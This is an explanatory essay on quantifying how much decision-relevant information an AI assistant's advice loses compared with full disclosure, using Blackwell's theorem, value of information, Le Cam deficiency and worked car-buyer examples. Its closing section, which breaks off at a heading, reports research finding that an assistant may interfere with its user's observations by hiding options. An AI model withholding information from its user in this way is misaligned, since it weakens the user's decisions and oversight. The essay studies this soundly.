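# Measuring how much decision-relevant information an AI assistant destroys compared with full disclosure

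## What it means for advice to lose information

An AI assistant that reads documents, searches the web or examines data for someone usually passes on only part of what it found. Most omissions do no harm, but some change what the person does. A buyer might walk away from a good car because of a vague warning, or an investor might sell after reading a summary that left out the caveat explaining a bad quarter. The decision-relevant information that the assistant destroyed is the difference between how well the user can expect to do when choosing after full disclosure and when choosing after hearing only the assistant's message. Full disclosure means the user receives everything the assistant observed that bears on the choice.

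Measuring what an assistant leaves out requires two ideas that predate AI assistants. The first is Blackwell's theory, which ranks sources of information without assigning them numbers. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), David Blackwell asked when one experiment is better than another for everyone, whatever they plan to do with the result. The second is the value of information, a number that applies only to one person facing one decision. *Value of Information* (2017) traces the expected value of perfect information, an upper limit on what any new information can be worth, to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961.

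### A car, a buyer and a cautious assistant

The state is the fact, unknown to the user, that determines which choice is best. For someone thinking of buying a used car, the state could be whether the car is sound or faulty. The prior p(s) is the probability the user assigns to each state s before any advice. Suppose it is one half for each state.

An information source is a rule giving the probability σ(m | s) of each message m in each state s. Blackwell called such a rule an experiment. It can be written as a table with a row for each state and a column for each message, where each row adds up to 1. Suppose an inspection report reveals whether a car is sound, and a cautious assistant has read the report. The assistant warns about every faulty car and 40% of the sound ones, perhaps because even a good car's report mentions worn tyres.

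| State | "Warning" | "All clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0 |

On hearing a message, the user turns the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule, where the sum runs over all states t:

p(s | m) = p(s) σ(m | s) / Σₜ p(t) σ(m | t)

After "all clear" the car is certainly sound, since a faulty car never gets that message. After a warning, the probability that it is sound is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The buyer hears "all clear" 30% of the time and a warning 70% of the time, so the weighted average of the two posteriors is 50%, the same as the prior. The online QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives this as a general property of information sources. A user who interprets the messages correctly cannot, on average, become more optimistic or more pessimistic.

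A decision problem is a set of actions and a payoff u(a, s) for each action a in each state s. This buyer can either buy the car or not. Buying has a payoff of 1 if the car is sound and −4 if it is faulty, and not buying has a payoff of 0. If q is the probability that the car is sound, the expected payoff of buying is q − 4(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 0.8.

The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing best with a source, minus that of choosing best without it. Liang, in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines it by a formula that comes to this when states and messages are finite in number:

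V(σ) = Σₘ P(m) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | m) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Without advice, buying would yield 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 on average, so the buyer doesn't buy and gets 0. With the full report, the buyer buys every sound car and no faulty one, and gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. With the cautious assistant, the buyer buys only after "all clear", which happens 30% of the time and always yields 1. After a warning, buying would yield about −2.6 on average, so the buyer declines. The assistant's advice is therefore worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

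These figures assume that the user makes the best possible use of each message. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, call such a user's expected payoff the rational agent benchmark, and nobody with the same messages can beat it on average. Real people may do worse, but the definition is useful partly because it excludes users' mistakes and counts only the loss that comes from the message.

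*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses a rival definition from Ronald Howard, who in 1966 took the value of information to be the most a person would pay for it. That amount equals the difference in expected payoff for someone who weighs every dollar equally, but the two can differ for someone averse to risk.

### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

A garbling is a message that someone could produce from another message by adding noise or merging cases, without looking at the state again. In terms of tables, a source P is a garbling of a source Q when

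P = QM

for some noise matrix M. The matrix has a row for each message of the original source and a column for each message of the new one, and each entry is the probability of replacing the first by the second. Its rows, too, add up to 1. The essential thing, in the account that Börgers gives in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (2023), is that the noise does not depend on the state. Whoever does the garbling sees only the original message.

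A report that reveals the state has the identity matrix as its table, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying the identity by any M gives M, so every source is a garbling of this report, as Liang notes. The noise matrix that turns full disclosure into the cautious assistant's table is therefore that table itself.

Most reports are less reliable than that. An example of Liang's, moved into a garage, shows what garbling looks like when the original is itself uncertain. Two mechanics examine the car. Each gives the right verdict three times in four, and their errors are independent. An assistant that passes on both verdicts has this table:

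| State | Both "sound" | First "sound", second "faulty" | First "faulty", second "sound" | Both "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| Faulty | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 |

Suppose instead that the assistant mentions only the first mechanic. The noise matrix then sends the first two columns to "sound" and the last two to "faulty". Adding the columns within each pair gives 3/4 and 1/4 in the top row and 1/4 and 3/4 in the bottom row, which is the table for one mechanic alone.

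Blackwell's theorem links this operation on tables to what people can do with information. For two sources P and Q, the following are equivalent:

1. P is a garbling of Q.
2. Q is worth at least as much as P in every decision problem and for every prior.
3. The posteriors that Q produces are more spread out than those that P produces, around the same average.

When these hold, Q ranks above P in the Blackwell order. The example of the two mechanics shows what "more spread out" means. After one verdict, the buyer's probability that the car is sound is either 75% or 25%, with equal chances. After two verdicts, it is 90% with probability 5/16, 50% with probability 3/8, and 10% with probability 5/16. The second verdict splits each old posterior into a higher and a lower one that average to the old value. For example, 75% becomes 90% with probability 5/8 and 50% with probability 3/8. Statisticians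 call this a mean-preserving spread. Checking for it at a single prior is enough, provided that prior gives every state some chance.

The equivalence took a few years to establish. In 1951 Blackwell proved that a garbling is never better for any decision, but he proved the reverse only for problems with two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the reverse for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

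Garbling a message can never help its user, because a user who has the original message and the noise matrix can draw the noise privately and produce a garbled message with the same probabilities. The user can then act on it as before, and may be able to do better by using the original directly. For example, a warning that covers all the faulty cars and some sound ones forces the buyer to treat them all alike. If the message kept the sound and faulty cars separate, the buyer could still treat them alike but could also treat them differently.

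The reverse direction is less obvious and matters more for judging assistants. If P is not a garbling of Q, then some pattern of behaviour, meaning a set of probabilities for each action in each state, is possible with P but not with Q. The patterns possible with Q form a convex set, so a flat surface can separate this pattern from them. Liang's proof uses the coefficients of that surface as payoffs, which define a decision problem where P does strictly better than Q. So if an assistant's messages are not a garbling of a competitor's, a user facing such a problem should prefer the assistant's messages.

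All this assumes that the user knows how the messages are produced and responds in the best way. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) proves that more information can harm someone who follows a fixed rule instead. Knowing a message's source can also be informative in itself. In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) study users who see a claim but not its source, as often happens with summaries by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind most AI assistants. These users can rely only on the average of the possible sources.

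The car buyer example shows how much value can be lost when a report's source is omitted. Suppose half of all reports come from a garage that is always right and half from one that tosses a coin. A buyer who sees the garage's name has perfect information half the time, which is worth 0.25. Without the name, a verdict of "sound" is correct 75% of the time. The buyer needs 80% to buy, so they never do, and the reports are worth nothing to them. An assistant that repeats every verdict word for word but omits the garage's name therefore destroys all of the reports' value.

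### The lost share

The Blackwell order has two gaps as a yardstick. Many pairs of sources have no place in it relative to each other, and then, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points out, no ranking holds in every context. And where it does rank two sources, Immorlica and colleagues observe, it gives no measure of how much better one is. A figure for the damage has to come from a particular decision. For a stated decision problem,

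lost share = 1 − V(advice) / V(full disclosure)

Full disclosure is worth 0.5 to the buyer and the cautious advice 0.3, so the lost share is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 40%. This equals the assistant's rate of false warnings because each one makes this buyer miss one good purchase and nothing else goes wrong. If the assistant also cleared a few faulty cars, the two figures would differ.

The formula is a normalisation, and weather forecasters have long used a similar one. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* describes a user who can pay a cost C for protection against weather that would otherwise cause a loss L. The user should pay whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. (The car buyer faces the same kind of choice. Staying away gives up a gain of 1, and a faulty car is 5 worse than a sound one, so the buyer should stay away when the probability of a fault exceeds 1/5.) Forecasters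 express the user's savings on a scale from 0, no better than knowing only the climate, to 1, perfect knowledge of the coming weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) describes the result as the fraction of a perfect forecast's benefit that the actual forecast provides. One minus that fraction is the share of the benefit lost relative to perfect foresight.

Perfect foresight is a strict standard for an assistant, though. In the example of the two mechanics, knowing the car's true state is worth 0.5 to the buyer. Hearing both mechanics is worth only about 0.16, because the buyer buys only when both say "sound", which happens 5 times in 16, and then gains 0.5 on average. An assistant that passes on both verdicts would therefore show a 69% loss against perfect foresight, even though it withheld nothing. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures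 for engineering and environmental decision support*, face the same difficulty with floods and nuclear waste sites, where some uncertainty is pure chance and no study can remove it. They propose a normalisation that accounts for the difference between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. For an assistant, the corresponding step is to divide by the value of what it observed instead of the value of perfect foresight.

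With that denominator, the assistant that mentions only the first mechanic has a lost share of 100% for the car buyer, because one verdict never raises the probability above 75% and the buyer never buys. The same omission loses nothing for someone who earns 1 for guessing the car's state correctly. That guess is right 75% of the time with either one mechanic or two, since the guesser has only a 50% chance of being right when the two disagree. Liang sets this as an exercise to show that information can change beliefs and still be worthless for a given decision, so a lost share means little unless the decision problem is stated with it.

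The lost share stays the same if the payoffs are converted to another currency, or if a fixed bonus is added in one state whatever the user does. If the advice is a garbling of what full disclosure would convey, the lost share lies between 0 and 100%. If full disclosure is worth nothing to the user, the lost share is undefined because the formula divides by zero, and if it is worth very little, the percentage becomes misleading. Suppose one user loses all of an information value of 0.01, and another loses a tenth of a value of 10. Their average lost share is 55%, but together they have lost only about 10% of the total value. It is safer to report the absolute loss beside the percentage, and to add up values over users before dividing.

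### Three meanings of full disclosure

The denominator also depends on what counts as full disclosure, which researchers do not all define the same way. The choice of definition can change the result a good deal.

The broadest baseline is everything the assistant observed. Guo and colleagues use this kind of benchmark for predictive models, measuring the best expected payoff of someone who sees all the inputs. The model's prediction, and any explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction, is a garbling of the inputs, so neither can help an ideal user who already has them. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies the argument to several LLM agents that each hold private information, where no way of combining that information can do better than having all of it.

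This baseline comes closest to measuring what an assistant withheld, but it is the hardest to define because there is no definite list of what a model learned in training, as there is for pages fetched during a conversation. The baseline also has to account for what the user knows, since omitting a fact they already have loses them nothing. The prior in the formula should therefore be the user's probabilities when they ask.

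A narrower baseline is the content of a single source text. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the decision that a reader model reaches from a summary of a company filing with the one it reaches from the filing itself. A researcher can do this with any document, without knowing what else the assistant had seen. But an assistant that never fetched the important document loses nothing on this measure. An assistant may also add something true from elsewhere, such as a recall notice for that model of car. Its message is then no longer a garbling of the text, and the lost share can be negative.

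Neither of these baselines accounts for length, and users don't ask an assistant for the whole filing, so a third baseline is the best message of the same length. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, Arda and Yener (2025) work out how short a summary can be for a given average distortion, and so the least distortion any summariser can achieve within a length limit. Their small example has four equally likely texts of four digits each, and a table scores how badly each possible summary misrepresents each text. The best summariser has an average distortion of 0.75 with one-digit summaries, 0.25 with two digits, and zero with three. Their distortion measures how much a summary differs from its text, but their definition allows other scores, so one could use the user's lost payoff instead.

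A limit on length seldom makes advice about a single known decision less valuable, because a message that names the best action delivers everything the information is worth for that decision. The car buyer has two actions, so one word, "buy" or "don't", can deliver the full 0.5. Length matters when there are more actions than possible messages, or when the assistant does not know what the user stands to gain and lose.

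Suppose a user must pick one of four cars, exactly one of which is sound, and earns 1 for picking it. A blind pick succeeds a quarter of the time, so full disclosure is worth 0.75. If the assistant can send only one of two messages, its advice can lead the user to at most two of the cars. The user then succeeds at most half the time, so the best two-message advice is worth 0.25. The message limit alone therefore loses two thirds of the value. If an assistant's two-message advice were worth 0.15, its lost share would be 80% measured against full disclosure and 40% measured against the best two-message advice.

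*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) proves that if a sender is limited to k different messages, allowing one more adds at most 2/(k − 1) times the payoff the sender can already achieve. This limit shrinks as k grows, and with 11 messages, a twelfth adds at most 20%. The paper's sender may want to steer the receiver, and an honest adviser is the special case in which the two have the same payoffs.

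## A car inspection report and two assistants that cannot be ranked

The cautious assistant never clears a faulty car, but it warns about 40% of the sound ones. A hypothetical lenient assistant reads the same inspection reports and never warns about a sound car, but it misses 40% of the faulty ones, perhaps because it skips the technical pages where some of the serious faults appear.

| State | "Warning" | "All clear" |
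|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Half of all cars are sound, as before. The lenient assistant gives a warning 30% of the time, and only when the car is faulty. It says "all clear" the other 70% of the time, and the probability that the car is sound is then 0.5/0.7, or about 71%.

### A wary buyer and a keen buyer

The wary buyer is the one from the earlier example, who gains 1 from a sound car, loses 4 on a faulty one and so needs to be more than 80% sure that the car is sound. A keen buyer, perhaps a mechanic who can fix most faults cheaply, gains 4 from a sound car and loses 1 on a faulty one. If q is the probability that the car is sound, the keen buyer's expected gain from buying is 4q − (1 − q), which is positive when q is above 20%.

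The lenient assistant is useless to the wary buyer, because even after an "all clear" the car has only a 71% chance of being sound, which is too low for that buyer to buy. The keen buyer would buy without any advice and make 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on average. Full disclosure raises that to 2 by preventing every purchase of a faulty car. The lenient assistant prevents 60% of those purchases and raises the average to 1.8. The cautious assistant doesn't help the keen buyer, who would buy even after a warning because the car still has a 29% chance of being sound.

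| | Wary buyer | Keen buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of full disclosure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the cautious advice | 0.3 | 0 |
| Value of the lenient advice | 0 | 0.3 |
| Lost share, cautious | 40% | 100% |
| Lost share, lenient | 100% | 40% |

By Blackwell's theorem, a reversal like this is possible only if neither assistant's messages are a garbling of the other's, which we can check from the tables. Suppose someone tries to produce the cautious assistant's messages from the lenient one's by issuing a warning with probability a after a lenient warning and b after a lenient "all clear". Sound cars always get a lenient "all clear" but must get a cautious warning 40% of the time, so b must be 0.4. Faulty cars must always get a cautious warning, so 0.6a + 0.4b = 1, which makes a equal to 1.4, too large for a probability. Producing the lenient assistant's messages from the cautious one's is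 also impossible, because it would require turning a cautious "all clear" into a lenient warning with probability −0.4.

With two states and two messages, a quicker test is to compare posteriors. One source is a garbling of another exactly when both its posteriors lie between the other's. The cautious assistant's posteriors are 29% and 100%, and the lenient assistant's are 0% and 71%. Neither range contains the other, so neither assistant is a garbling of the other.

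Like these two assistants, most pairs of sources are not comparable in the Blackwell order, as *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018) notes. A developer who asks which of two assistants destroys less information should therefore expect the answer to depend on the user.

### The lost share at every threshold

For a buyer deciding whether to buy, only the ratio of gain to loss affects the choice. The buyer's threshold c is the loss on a faulty car divided by the gain plus the loss, so it is 0.8 for the wary buyer and 0.2 for the keen one. If the gain and loss sum to 1, the buyer gains 1 − c from a sound car, loses c on a faulty one, and expects q − c from buying, where q is the probability that the car is sound. Full disclosure is then worth half of c or half of 1 − c, whichever is smaller.

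| Threshold c | Value of full disclosure | Lost share, cautious | Lost share, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 93% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 40% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 40% | 100% |

A buyer with a threshold above 0.5 would not buy without advice, so information helps only by identifying sound cars to buy. The cautious assistant clears 60% of those, so its lost share is 40% at every threshold in this range. A buyer with a threshold below 0.5 would buy without advice, so information helps only by identifying faulty cars to avoid. The cautious assistant flags all of them, but it also flags so many sound cars that a buyer with a threshold below 2/7 ignores the warnings. Between 2/7 and 1/2, the buyer heeds the warnings and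 misses some sound cars, and the lost share is 0.4/c − 0.4. The lenient assistant's curve is the mirror image.

These curves cover more than yes-or-no purchases. With two states, the expected payoff of any action is a straight line when plotted against q. A user who always picks the best action gets the highest of these lines, so their best payoff v(q) is a chain of straight segments that gets steeper at each corner. Such a chain can be written as

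v(q) = a + bq + Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, q − cᵢ)

where the corners are at c₁, c₂ and so on, and wᵢ is the increase in slope at corner i. The part a + bq has the same average under every source, because the posteriors always average to the prior, so it adds nothing to the value of information. Each remaining term is wᵢ times the best payoff of a buyer with threshold cᵢ. The value of any source in the whole problem is therefore the sum of its values to these threshold buyers, with weights wᵢ.

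Suppose, for instance, that the wary buyer can also buy the car with a warranty, which changes the payoffs to 0.6 for a sound car and −0.4 for a faulty one. The best choice is to stay away when q is below 0.4, take the warranty when q is between 0.4 and 0.9, and buy without it when q is above 0.9. The slope rises by 1 at the first corner and by 4 at the second. Full disclosure is worth 1 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.4, and each corner contributes half of that. The cautious assistant loses 60% at the first corner and 40% at the second, or 50% overall. The lenient assistant loses 40% at the first and 100% at the second, or 70% overall.

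When a user can choose from a continuous range of actions, the sum becomes an integral. An important case is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits Schervish (1989) with the theorem that every sufficiently regular proper scoring rule for two outcomes is a weighted mixture of threshold problems.

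Forecasters use the same idea to compare forecasts for many users at once. A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average loss against the user's threshold. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that a forecast whose curve is lower throughout does better under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, which forecast does better depends on how the thresholds are weighted. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) found this with two sets of solar flare forecasts, MCSTAT and ASSA. The cautious and lenient assistants' curves also cross, at a threshold of 0.5.

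With three or more states, a user's beliefs no longer lie on a line, and the corners of v become edges that can run in any direction, so no family of problems with a single parameter covers every decision.

### Le Cam's deficiency

The statistician Lucien Le Cam found a way to put a number on any two sources, including unranked ones. His deficiency measures how badly one source fails to imitate another when the imitator adds noise in the best possible way. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, gives the general definition. For finite tables P and Q it is

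δ(P, Q) = min over M of max over s of ½ Σₘ |(PM)(m | s) − Q(m | s)|

where M ranges over all noise matrices. The half-sum is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The deficiency is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P.

To measure an assistant against full disclosure, we set P to the assistant's table and Q to the report that reveals the state. Someone imitating the report from the cautious assistant's messages should say "sound" after "all clear". After a warning, they can say "sound" with some probability x. This makes them wrong about a sound car with probability 0.4(1 − x) and about a faulty car with probability x. The larger of these error probabilities is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.4/1.4, so the deficiency is 2/7, or about 0.286. Swapping the states gives the same deficiency for the lenient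 assistant. Each assistant also has a deficiency of about 0.171 relative to the other, so neither can imitate the other exactly.

Le Cam proved that for any decision problem with losses between 0 and 1, and any rule for using Q, a user of P can find a rule whose expected loss is at most δ higher in every state. The bound holds for any prior and any payoffs within that limit on losses. Someone who earns 1 for guessing the car's state correctly therefore loses at most 0.286 on average by hearing the cautious assistant instead of reading the report. The loss is largest when the guesser is initially 5/7 sure that the car is sound. A warning then leaves the odds even, so the assistant's advice doesn't improve the guess. If the odds start even, the average loss is 0.2.

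The guarantee can be too weak to be useful for users who stand to lose much more from one mistake than from another. The wary buyer can lose at most 4 from a mistake, so the guarantee limits the loss compared with full disclosure to 4 × 0.286, or about 1.14. But full disclosure is worth only 0.5 to this buyer, so even an assistant that said nothing would satisfy the limit.

A small deficiency can also come with a large lost share. Suppose a much better assistant warns about every faulty car and only 1% of sound ones, so its deficiency is just under 0.01. A keen buyer gains 199 from a sound car and loses 1 on a faulty one. Without advice, this buyer buys and makes 99 on average. Full disclosure adds 0.5 by preventing the faulty purchases. After a warning, the car still has about a 1% chance of being sound, which is enough for this buyer to buy anyway. The assistant's advice is worth nothing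 to this buyer, so the lost share is 100%, although the absolute loss is only 0.5 on a purchase worth 99. However rare false warnings are, some buyers are keen enough to ignore every warning.

If the user's prior is known, a weighted version gives a tighter number. van Rooyen and Williamson (2014), in *Le Cam meets LeCun*, replace the worst state by an average over the prior:

δₚ(P, Q) = min over M of Σₛ p(s) × ½ Σₘ |(PM)(m | s) − Q(m | s)|

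A computer can find the best M by linear programming. For even odds, both assistants score 0.2. The largest score over all priors is Le Cam's deficiency. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that such a score equals the largest gap in expected loss over all decision problems with bounded losses. (They leave out the ½ and let losses run from −1 to 1, which doubles both sides of the guarantee.) In this example, the guesser suffers that largest gap. For the wary buyer, the upper limit falls to 0.8, which is still above the 0.5 that full disclosure is worth.

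Banerjee and colleagues measure how far the imitation fails by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probabilities and the imitated ones. This measure connects deficiency to information theory but gives a looser guarantee. Both assistants have a weighted deficiency of about 0.37 bits, so their formula guarantees that the guesser's loss is at most 0.36, while the actual loss is 0.2.

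The calculations are easy here because the tables are two-by-two, but Mariucci notes that explicit computations of the deficiency are rare. For rich data such as images, Akdemir (*Le Cam Distortion*, 2025) searches only a limited family of noise rules and replaces total variation with a distance that is easier to estimate. Akdemir acknowledges that any guarantee then depends on whether the family contains the best rule and whether the estimate is accurate. Free-text advice would raise the same difficulty.

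### Mutual information and averages over decisions

Mutual information measures how much a source reduces uncertainty about the state, in bits. A user who thinks a car is equally likely to be sound or faulty has 1 bit of uncertainty. An "all clear" from the cautious assistant leaves no uncertainty, and a warning leaves 0.863 bits. Warnings have probability 0.7, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.863 = 0.604 bits. The cautious assistant therefore conveys 0.396 bits, and so does the lenient one. Garbling never raises mutual information, so this measure is always consistent with the Blackwell order. But it scores the two assistants equally even though one is useful to the wary buyer and the other is worthless.

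The tie depends on the prior. If 80% of cars are sound, the lenient assistant conveys 0.335 bits and the cautious one 0.222. A buyer who gains 1 from a sound car and loses 19 on a faulty one must be at least 95% sure a car is sound to buy it. The lenient assistant's "all clear" makes the buyer only 91% sure, so its advice is worth nothing to this buyer even though it conveys more bits. The cautious assistant's advice retains 60% of the value of full disclosure.

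Mutual information is also an average over threshold problems, although its definition doesn't refer to decisions. *Every pooling rule has its world* gives the weights for the logarithmic score, the scoring rule that corresponds to mutual information, and the weight on threshold c is 1/(c(1 − c) ln 2). With these weights, integrating the value of full disclosure over all thresholds gives exactly 1 bit, and integrating the value of either assistant gives 0.396 bits. A threshold of 0.01 has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. Someone who reports that an assistant lost 60% of the bits has therefore, in effect, chosen a population of users in which people with extreme stakes count heavily.

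Stating the chosen population makes the comparison more transparent. The Brier score, which penalises the squared error of a stated probability, gives every threshold equal weight. With that weighting, both assistants lose 57% of the value of full disclosure. If buyers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the cautious assistant loses 40% and the lenient one 74%. With three wary buyers for every keen one, the figures are 55% and 85%. The description of the population has to include how much each user has at stake as well as their threshold.

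Some familiar summary figures hide such a choice. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.8 for both assistants, is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty car looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes Hand's result that, for classifiers whose stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, this area corresponds to an average over a particular distribution of cost ratios, which the paper calls undesirable. That distribution might not match the cost ratios of any real group of users.

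Averaging over an openly chosen population of users always gives a number with a plain meaning, but that number can be no better than the evidence about who the users are. If a developer doesn't know whether most of them are wary or keen, publishing the whole threshold curve is more informative than publishing an average.

### Lehmann's order for monotone problems

We can also rank more sources by leaving out decision problems that nobody is likely to face. In a monotone problem, states and actions each have a natural order and higher actions suit higher states, as when a buyer chooses how much to pay for a car of uncertain quality. Lehmann proposed an order for such problems in 1988. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that it ranks more pairs than Blackwell's because a source has to do better in fewer problems to rank above another.

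Lehmann's order cannot rank the cautious and lenient assistants, because the two buyers disagree about which is better and both face monotone problems, in which buying suits the better state. Lehmann's order adds rankings only when there are three or more states. Suppose a car is equally likely to be faulty, worn or sound, and two garages each give a verdict of "good" or "bad".

| Probability of "good" | Faulty | Worn | Sound |
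|---|---|---|---|
| Garage A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Garage B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Garage B's verdict is not a garbling of garage A's. However much noise is added to A's verdict, the probability of "good" would change in two equal steps, but B's rises by 0.3 and then by 0.1. *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) gives a test that covers this case. It applies when A's "good" becomes relatively more likely in each higher state (the monotone likelihood ratio property). Garage A is at least as good in every monotone problem if B's verdicts always shift the odds between neighbouring states by an amount between the shifts from A's two verdicts. Moving from faulty to worn makes A's "good" 5 times as likely and A's "bad" 0.56 times as likely. B's factors are 2 and 0.57, which are both within that range. B's factors for moving from worn to sound also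 lie between A's.

Garage A is worth 0.27 and garage B 0.13 to a buyer who loses 1 on a faulty car, breaks even on a worn one and gains 1 on a sound one. The ranking reverses for a dealer who repairs worn cars for resale, making 2 on a worn car and losing 1 on any other because sound cars cost too much. Garage A is worth nothing to this dealer, whose expected profit is zero after either verdict, while garage B is worth 0.07. Lehmann's order ranks the garages only because it excludes decision-makers like this dealer.

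The order also requires messages that satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property for the chosen ranking of states. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a firm whose profits are highest under a centrist parliament, lower under a right-wing one and lowest under a left-wing one. A poll that measures how far left or right voters lean violates the property when the states are ordered by profit. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that if a source with two messages violates the property, it ranks above only its own garblings, even when the decision problems are restricted.

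### Many independent reports

Sources that are unranked after one report can become ranked after many. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, study when this happens. They say that P dominates Q in large samples if, for every large enough n, n independent reports from P rank above n from Q in the Blackwell order. Their answer for two states uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how different a source's messages are in the two states. For states s and r and any positive t other than 1, the divergence is

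Rₜ(s, r) = 1/(t − 1) × log Σₘ P(m | s)ᵗ P(m | r)¹⁻ᵗ

and at t = 1 it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their theorem covers almost all pairs of sources in which no message proves either state. P dominates Q in large samples exactly when P has the larger divergence at every t, whichever of the two states comes first in the formula.

One half of the proof is short. Each divergence increases with the source's value in a particular decision problem, and the divergences of independent reports add up. So if Q has the larger divergence at some t, it stays more valuable in that problem however many reports the user collects. For the other half, Mu and colleagues compare how quickly the chance of misleading evidence shrinks as reports accumulate.

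An example from Azrieli can be told with two mechanics. The first always gives a verdict, which is right 90% of the time. The second proves the car's state half the time and otherwise finds nothing. After one report, someone guessing the state is right 90% of the time with the first mechanic and 75% with the second, but a buyer who needs 95% certainty can use only the second mechanic's proof. As the number of reports n grows, the chance that no proof has turned up falls as 0.5ⁿ, faster than the chance that most verdicts are wrong, which falls roughly as 0.6ⁿ. With enough reports, the second mechanic is therefore better for everyone. The theorem still holds when, as here, only the better source can prove a state.

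A direct calculation shows that the occasional proof beats the verdict in every decision problem with six reports of each, but not with seven, because the guesser is then right 99.73% of the time with the verdicts and 99.61% with the proofs. From ten reports onwards, the proofs always win. For a single report at even odds, mutual information gives the opposite ranking, with 0.53 bits for the verdict and 0.5 for the proof. Mu and colleagues also derive a general bound on how many reports are enough, but describe it as far from tight.

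Even large samples cannot rank the cautious and lenient assistants, because no number of cautious messages can prove a car faulty and no number of lenient ones can prove a car sound. The large-sample comparison also requires reports with independent errors, and asking an assistant ten times about the same inspection report may just produce the same mistaken warning ten times. The theorem is more relevant to a user who has other sources, since Mu and colleagues prove that the same condition on divergences determines whether some independent source could make P plus that source better than Q plus that source for everyone.

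For more than two states, Mu and colleagues found conditions that a source must meet to be more informative than another in large samples, and conjectured that these conditions were also sufficient. In September 2026, Liu disproved the conjecture in *Blackwell Boundaries* with two sources that each have two messages.

| Probability of the first message | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
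| Source P | 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Source Q | 1/2 | 2/5 | 11/15 |

P meets all the conditions, yet Liu proves that, for every n, n reports from P do not dominate n reports from Q. For any set of n messages, let x be its probability in state 1 divided by its probability in state 0, and let y be the same ratio for state 2. Every set from P gives a point on the curve xy = (16/25)ⁿ. The set from Q in which all n messages are the second one also gives a point on this curve. If Q's reports were a garbling of P's, this point would be a weighted average of P's points. But the curve bends, so any average of different points on it lies strictly above it. Q's point would therefore have to coincide with one of P's, which is impossible for any n above zero because it would require a power of 4 to equal a power of 9.

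Liu also extends the quick test for two states and two messages to cases where the source that might dominate has as many messages as there are states. With three states, its three messages give three points (x, y). If these points form a triangle, the source dominates another source exactly when all of the other's points lie inside the triangle or on its edge, provided every message of both sources is possible in state 0. The test is less useful for repeated reports, since a batch of them usually has more distinct outcomes than there are states.

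## An assistant that hides options from its user

So far, the user has learned about the car only through the assistant. An assistant that runs commands on someone's computer or filters their search results can also remove things the user would otherwise have seen. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) finds that even an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants should sometimes do this, which affects how to measure the information an assistant destroys.

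Emmons and colleagues model a game in which a user and an assistant receive the same payoff, but only the user knows which outcomes are good. Each may see only part of the world. The assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff, but given the user a strictly more informative observation. In Blackwell's sense, one observation is more informative than another if the user could produce the second by garbling the first. They avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows how the assistant behaves still ends up with correct probabilities, though with less certainty.

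The definition doesn't account for what the user already knows. If someone has already seen which version of Linux their computer runs, stopping them from seeing it again can count as interference, even though they lose nothing. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but keep the definition because it is simple.

### The edited software list

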